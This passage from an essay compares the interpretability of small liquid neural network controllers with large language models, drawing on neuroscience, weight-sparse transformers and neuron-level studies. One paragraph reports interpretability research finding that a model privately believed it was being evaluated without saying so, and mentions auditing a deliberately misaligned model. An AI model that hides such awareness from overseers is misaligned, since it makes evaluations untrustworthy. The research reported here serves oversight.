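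Moving complexity into an encoder can still help if the encoder's features have known meanings. If one feature is the car's distance from the edge of the road and another is the curvature ahead, a small controller that uses them is easier to interpret than a single large network. Researchers can also test the encoder separately by comparing its distances with measured ones. They can't do this with the driving encoder because its features have no known meanings.

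### The same rhythm from different circuits

Even when none of a small circuit's complexity is hidden, we may learn little about how it works from its behaviour. The best-known evidence comes from the pyloric circuit of crabs and lobsters, in which three kinds of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order to move food through the stomach. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a version with three cells and seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths and each cell five or six possible sets of internal properties, then ran all 20,250,000 combinations.

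About 4 million of these circuits, or 20%, produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, all 15 were within the measured range. These circuits included every combination of cell types, and all but one of the synapses appeared at every strength tested, from absent to very strong. The exception was the synapse from the LP cell to the PY cell, which was almost always weak. In one pair of circuits with nearly identical rhythms, every conductance that the researchers compared differed by at least a factor of three.

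Circuits with the same synapses could also behave quite differently if their cells had different internal properties. A wiring diagram is therefore a poor guide to behavior when the neurons are expressive, even if it includes the strength of every connection. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that, in a later version of the model, the rhythm tolerates changes in the synapses better than changes inside the cells. The model has only three cells, but *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* counts 31 membrane and synaptic parameters in it.

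Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of simulations can establish how real animals are built. Their objection matters less for artificial networks, where researchers can produce the same effect directly. Stolting and Beer (2026), in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, searched for settings of a three-neuron CT-RNN, which has only 15 parameters, that produce the lobster's burst order and timing. Across the 100 solutions they collected, seven parameters each ranged over more than 94% of their permitted values.

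The 100 networks had similar rhythms but reacted differently to disturbances. Stolting and Beer changed two of the biases in each network and searched for a rule that would restore the rhythm by automatically adjusting those biases based on each neuron's average activity. For 71 networks, they found a rule that worked after every disturbance tested. For 26, the rules worked only after some disturbances, and for three they never worked.

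Unlike a biologist, an analyst of an artificial network knows all the parameters. The existence of other solutions doesn't prevent the analyst from working out how a particular controller steers, but it does mean that good driving is not evidence for a proposed mechanism, because many mechanisms produce equally good driving. An explanation may also stop being correct after retraining, even if the wiring stays the same. Two copies of a controller could drive identically on the test road and then fail differently in snow. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that disturbing circuits that look identical can reveal how they differ, so an analyst should repeat at least the ablations after each training run.

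### What the worm's wiring diagram leaves out

The worm *C. elegans* provides a second warning, because biologists know its wiring so well. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate the neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded. Of the 23,433 neuron pairs they measured across 113 worms, 1,310 (about 6%) showed a response reliable enough to pass their strict statistical test.

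They then simulated the responses that the wiring diagram predicts. Overall, these matched the measurements so poorly that predicting the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Next, they fitted the strength and sign of each connection to the measurements, without adding connections missing from the diagram. This improved the agreement, but it was still poor.

Part of the reason is that neurons also communicate by releasing small proteins that drift to other cells. For example, activating the neuron RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron that, according to the diagram, should hardly have responded. The responses were weaker or absent in mutant worms that cannot release these proteins normally. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only in this way. One is the left and right AVD neurons, which belong to the tap-withdrawal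 circuit that Lechner and colleagues borrowed in 2018. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* maps the possible signals of this kind across the whole animal and finds that they form a dense network.

These results are limited because the worms were immobilised and came from an engineered strain that is less active than normal worms, and because the simulated responses relied on assumptions about how fast signals travel. However, the lack of response in some directly connected pairs does not depend on the simulation.

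An artificial controller has no drifting proteins, and all its synapses and their strengths are known, so this gap between diagram and behaviour cannot occur. The worm results do weaken the argument that a circuit is understandable because it copies a well-understood animal. The parking circuit's use of AVA and AVB for opposite turns is an interesting resemblance to the worm, but it can't replace an experiment on the parking circuit itself.

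The method of Randi and colleagues would also be useful for artificial networks. One neuron may affect another weakly through a direct connection but strongly through other neurons, and their map records the combined effect of all routes. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* makes such a map for a simulated worm circuit by stimulating one neuron at a time. In the 19-neuron driving controller, 19 runs, one for each neuron, would cover all 342 ordered pairs. Because LTC neurons respond differently in different states, an analyst would need separate maps for straight roads and bends.

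### How far LTC neurons are from these extremes

One defense of small liquid networks is that an LTC neuron resembles none of the extreme cases. The neuron's equation has a fixed form, each of its parameters has a physical meaning, and nobody has designed its curve to encode a catalogue of functions. This defense is largely right for the controller, and some of it can be made precise.

Yarotsky proves that a feedforward network of fixed size cannot approximate every continuous function if it uses only common curves such as the logistic curve or the hyperbolic tangent. The proof relies on an upper limit to how many times the output can change sign as the input varies. This limit depends on the network's size and curves but not on its weights, so the network cannot approximate a wave that changes sign more often. The limit does not apply to networks that use the sine, because the sine oscillates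 forever.

An LTC network is recurrent, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. But each step of its solver consists of sums, products, quotients and logistic curves, so the same counting argument should give a limit on complexity for any fixed number of steps. That limit can grow with every step and may be enormous for a long drive, so it does not show that the controller is simple.

The memory the parameters occupy sets another limit. The driving controller's 1,065 parameters take up about 4 kilobytes if stored as ordinary 32-bit numbers. To check whether the controller relies on the later digits of these numbers, an analyst could round every parameter to three significant digits and repeat the drive. If the car steers as before, the controller does not need the extra precision. If it steers differently, the controller may rely on those digits, or it may have been close to an unstable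 point where any small change matters.

The LTC neuron is also much simpler than the neuron with delay loops or the cortical cell. Its state is one voltage, with no stored history. Its membrane is a single compartment, and how far each synapse opens depends only on the sending neuron. Synapses still affect each other through the shared voltage, but an analyst can calculate each one's current separately, which is impossible for the hundreds of units that imitate a cortical cell.

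The reply holds less well for later designs. The CfC network's three small neural networks and the LRC's changing capacitance have practical benefits, but they move complexity from the connections into the unit. Neuron counts alone would not show this difference between an LTC controller and a CfC controller.

The reply does not address the encoder. It also does not remove the ambiguity that Prinz and colleagues found, since the cells in their model obey membrane equations with physically meaningful parameters too. Each conductance in those cells was easy to define, but its value could vary widely without changing the rhythm. Likewise, an LTC controller may contain a synapse whose strength, threshold and direction are all clear, but which could be ten times stronger without affecting the steering.

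## Comparing small networks with large ones

Complexity can shift from the neurons to the parameters or the encoder, so anyone comparing two networks has to decide what to hold equal. With liquid networks, this decision can change which network does better in the comparison.

### What to hold equal

A fair comparison uses the same task, the same training data and, for networks that take camera images, the same encoder design. The networks should also perform about equally well. In a controller that hasn't learned to drive, some neurons' activity may hardly change, and these neurons get short rules and good interpretability scores.

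The experimenter then has to match either the number of neurons or the number of parameters. Farsang and colleagues did both with sparse networks in their 2024 simulations. With equal numbers of neurons, the LTC network crashed less often than the CT-RNN, but its neurons followed the road barely more closely. When the parameters were matched instead, its neurons followed the road more closely, but it crashed more often in summer. Combining the crash result from the first comparison with the correlation result from the second would make the LTC network look clearly better on both measures, which neither comparison shows.

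In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang and colleagues at MIT compared networks with the same number of cells because their interpretability scores apply to single cells. This is sensible for a question about cells, but it gives networks with more expressive cells more parameters.

Analysts who compare a small network with a large one should also put equal effort into each. Someone who spends a month on 19 neurons and an afternoon on a language model learns little about which is easier to understand.

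### Who has made the comparisons

Nearly all the published comparisons are between small networks. The 2020 road test comes closest to an exception, because its plain convolutional network had about five million parameters. But Hasani compared that network with the NCP using saliency maps and principal components, which don't test what any neuron does. Nobody appears to have trained a small and a large network for the same task, given both to analysts, and measured how well they could predict each network's behaviour.

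Many of the comparisons also come from the designers of the winning networks. Hasani co-wrote the decision-tree study, and the Vienna group that invented the LRC ran the comparison of nine cell types. The people who chose the tasks and scores therefore already expected a particular design to do well. This doesn't make the results wrong, and both groups published figures that count against their own designs.

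Independent researchers have mostly studied aspects of liquid networks other than interpretability. *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* compares them with ordinary recurrent networks on the three qualities in its title. Razzaq and colleagues, at the University of Science and Technology of China, compare computational requirements and training problems. They list training stability and better benchmarks among the open challenges, but not interpretability.

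*Liquid Neural Networks*, an overview for telecommunications engineers by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), repeats the claim without a new test. It describes liquid networks as much more interpretable and predicts that this will help operators see how a network allocates radio spectrum. As support, it cites the use of decision trees to turn neural activity into logical explanations. But Wang and colleagues applied their trees to the LSTM and GRU as well, so having such explanations isn't an advantage of liquid networks. Only the scores could show an advantage, and they depend on the choices described above.

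The best independent evidence for very small networks comes from Ji-An and colleagues, who drew complete phase portraits of networks with one or two GRU units.

### Whether simpler models help people

Interpretability scores are useful only if they predict what people can do with an explanation. For evidence of this link, the decision-tree study relies on an experiment by Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in which people worked with decision sets (lists of if-then rules). According to Wang and colleagues, people's response times and satisfaction were closely related to the explanation's size and the number of newly defined concepts in it.

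Wang and colleagues therefore count the new symbols in each neuron's rules. On the simulated runner, the NCP averaged 2.72 and the other networks averaged between 3.92 and 4.20. In driving, the GRU did slightly better than the NCP (1.75 compared with 1.88). These counts suggest that people would work through the NCP's rules for the runner faster, provided the rules are right. They don't measure whether a person would notice that a rule is wrong.

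Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) studied that problem in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a simple weighted formula that used either two or eight facts about the apartment. Some participants saw the formula's weights and others didn't. Those who saw the weights of the two-fact formula were best at predicting its output. But participants who saw the weights were worse at noticing and correcting the formula's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to attend to.

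Being able to simulate a formula with two inputs didn't help people supervise it, and a 19-neuron controller is far more complex. Researchers could run a similar experiment with the driving network. One group of engineers would see the camera image, another would see the image and all 19 traces, and both would say when the car was about to leave the road. If the second group did no better, the traces would be a poor safety display, though they might still help engineers debug the network afterwards. No such study of a liquid network seems to exist.

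### Learned features in large models

Interpreting large language models poses a different problem. These models are transformers, networks that process text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words). For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer uses and updates. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP layers contain the ordinary neurons.

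For years, many of these neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept by a pattern across several neurons. Suppose that two neurons represent three concepts by these pairs of activities:

$$(1,\ 0), \qquad (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

An activity of −0.5 in the first neuron fits two of the concepts, so this neuron has no meaning on its own.

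A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this. It turns the activities into a longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero at any moment. In the example, it could multiply the two activities by each pattern, add up the products and set negative results to zero. The activities (1, 0) then give the features 1, 0 and 0, which correctly identify the first concept. If the first two concepts occur together, the activities add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the features are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identify the right concepts but at half their strength.

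Analysts then trace how features affect each other and call the result a circuit. Because the circuit describes the features, it includes the second network's errors. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) objects that this approach hides complex computations that researchers only partly understand, so a circuit may reflect the chosen features as well as the model.

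### Fewer connections instead of fewer neurons

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers that need no second network to interpret them. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand, so each neuron had only a few connections.

They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could without exceeding a fixed error, replacing each removed part's activity with its average. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Few studies of liquid networks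 compare models at equal performance in this way.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the model, an attention head uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second signal to the place where the quoted text has to end.

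Another circuit detects whether a list of numbers is nested inside another list. It marks every opening bracket and averages the marks over all the tokens so far. In a text of 10 tokens, two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. But in a text of 40 tokens, two brackets give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would therefore close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

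This is a stronger test than the driving networks have had, because Gao and colleagues used an explanation to predict a failure that nobody had yet seen. They also found that each circuit could do its task when they held the rest of the model at average values, and that removing the circuit severely damaged performance.

The researchers worked through only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took roughly a day. At nine connections a day, the 253 synapses of the driving controller would take about a month. That is feasible, but nobody appears to have published such an analysis.

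Designers may do better to limit connections than neurons. When Gao and colleagues made a model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, it became both more capable and easier to interpret. In the driving simulations, removing connections also improved the CT-RNN's readability more than removing neurons did.

Part of the complexity moves into the pattern of connections. If one weight in a thousand remains, recording which ones takes about 11 bits per remaining weight, on top of the bits for its value. This pattern is easier to interpret than the digits of a large parameter, because an analyst can trace connections on a diagram.

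*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up study from 2026, finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. LTC neurons also have named parameters, such as a synapse's reversal potential, but the names come from the equation and stay the same whatever the synapse does in a particular controller.

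Weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable models. It is also still difficult to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The researchers have therefore begun to train sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, using small networks to translate between the two, so that the sparse model can serve as an explanation of the ordinary one. Their results with this method are preliminary.

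### Translating activity into text

A more recent approach, Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, explains activations in plain language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two copies of the language model under study. The first turns a list of activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The researchers train both copies together, rewarding accurate reconstruction.

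Researchers used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some tests, the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated, although its output did not mention this, and the researchers checked these cases with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents that had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents without it.

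The training rewards descriptions from which the activities can be reconstructed, and doesn't directly reward truth or clarity. A description could therefore contain a false statement that happens to help the second copy. This is Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible and faithful explanations, and it is why the separate checks matter. An analyst can see the activities of a 19-neuron controller without a translation, but a statement about what they mean needs the same checks.

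### Reading large models neuron by neuron

In 2020, Hasani said that identifying the role of every cell was impossible in larger models. Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, challenged this view in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons in modern language models can be understood directly. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate halves. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main role, 7% have two related roles, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

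He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how strong an activity must be to count and on what is considered one job. In his commentary *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns against comparing the 90% directly with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's earlier project explained in 2023. That figure came from an older model, GPT-2 XL. For the same model, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a new estimate of about 70%, from a random sample of 500 neurons. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so roughly 92,000 would still lack one main meaning.

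Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested part of the argument in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to inputs that look unrelated, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" for both. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. By contrast, the drawings of the driving controller show when each neuron is active but not what it does to the steering.

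Single neurons can also detect harmful text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers found that chosen neurons generally do this better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The remaining difficulty is that even if every neuron has a clear meaning, explaining one token in a larger model involves more of them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind Cammarata's essay, tests how many neurons a model needs for each token. In one Qwen model, using just the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), an independent replication, applied the same limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from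 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

Hindustan Times reports a further objection from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, that understanding neurons separately can't guarantee understanding the whole network. For example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects might play a part in something dangerous when it is active together with an unrelated neuron. The driving controller has 171 pairs of neurons, compared with about 47 billion in GPT-2 XL, so an experimenter could force each pair in the controller to be active and record the steering. This advantage of the small network grows with the number of neurons in each combination.

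Anthropic and Google DeepMind now put less weight on explaining networks completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. This has proven difficult, and the team now favours work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams study general-purpose models, so their difficulty is weak evidence about whether a parking circuit can be explained completely.

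### Whether liquid networks scale

If small liquid networks are easier to interpret, it would be useful to build larger ones that keep this advantage. Three designs are steps toward this, but each leaves out part of the original neuron.

| Design | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel LRC (2025) | Conductance and capacitance that change | Direct connections between neurons in a layer |
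| Liquid-S4 | Dynamics that depend on the input | The LTC neuron's separate synapses |
| LFM2 | Signals multiplied by factors that depend on the input | The differential equation |

The 2025 version of the LRC by Farsang and Grosu keeps the most of a small network's interpretability. Because neurons in the same layer don't affect each other directly, an analyst who knows a layer's input can draw a separate one-dimensional phase portrait for each neuron. A layer of 100 neurons then needs 100 simple drawings instead of one in 100 dimensions. However, neurons within a layer can't compete or activate each other in turn, as they do in the hand-wired parking circuit. In a network with several layers, the later layers again receive unnamed features as input. No one seems to have published such portraits for a trained network of this kind.

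Liquid-S4 combines the LTC idea with S4, a mostly linear model for long sequences. Razzaq and colleagues explain that Liquid-S4 can adapt its state updates to the input while still processing the sequence in parallel.

The largest models come from Liquid AI, a company that Hasani, Lechner and Amini founded with their MIT colleague Daniela Rus. The company's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of language models, the smallest of which has 350 million parameters, about 330,000 times as many as the 19-neuron driving controller. The models consist mainly of gated short convolutions, with a few attention blocks. A short convolution computes a weighted sum over a few neighbouring tokens, and a gate multiplies a signal by a number that depends on the input.

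Liquid AI's design keeps very little of the LTC neuron. Its convolutions have no voltage that drifts back to rest, and each covers only the last few tokens, so information from further back has to come through the attention blocks. No parameter is a conductance or a reversal potential. The input-dependent multiplication remains, but the LSTM had that in 1997. Liquid AI chose the design with a computer search that measured speed and memory use on the target devices, which is a good way to find a model for a phone but doesn't select for interpretability.

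No published study appears to have identified the roles of LFM2's neurons or shown that they are easier to interpret than those of other language models. The evidence from 19-neuron controllers doesn't apply to LFM2, because it is much larger and doesn't use their equation. Understanding it will probably require the same tools as understanding other large models.

### Where small networks make sense

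The case for a small network is strongest in narrow control tasks where a person can list everything the controller has to track, such as parking a robot from two coordinates and a heading, or keeping a pole upright. The inputs have names, and an engineer can feasibly run the ablations and perhaps produce a proof. None of this requires LTC neurons. The case is weaker with camera input unless the encoder's features have known meanings, and in the driving network they don't.

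The approach is hard to extend to general systems because they have to do so many things. The quotation-mark circuit needs nine connections to handle one small Python convention. Handling ten thousand such conventions would take 90,000 connections if the circuits shared none, and a programming assistant surely has to handle more than ten thousand. Fitting them all into a few neurons would either make each neuron serve many purposes or move the work into an encoder as large as the model it was meant to replace.

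A machine can contain both a small network and a large one. A large model might choose a drone's destination and pass the coordinates to a small controller, which flies the drone there. Engineers could then thoroughly test how the drone flies and enforce limits on its speed and height, but they would still have to interpret the large model to find out why it chose that destination.
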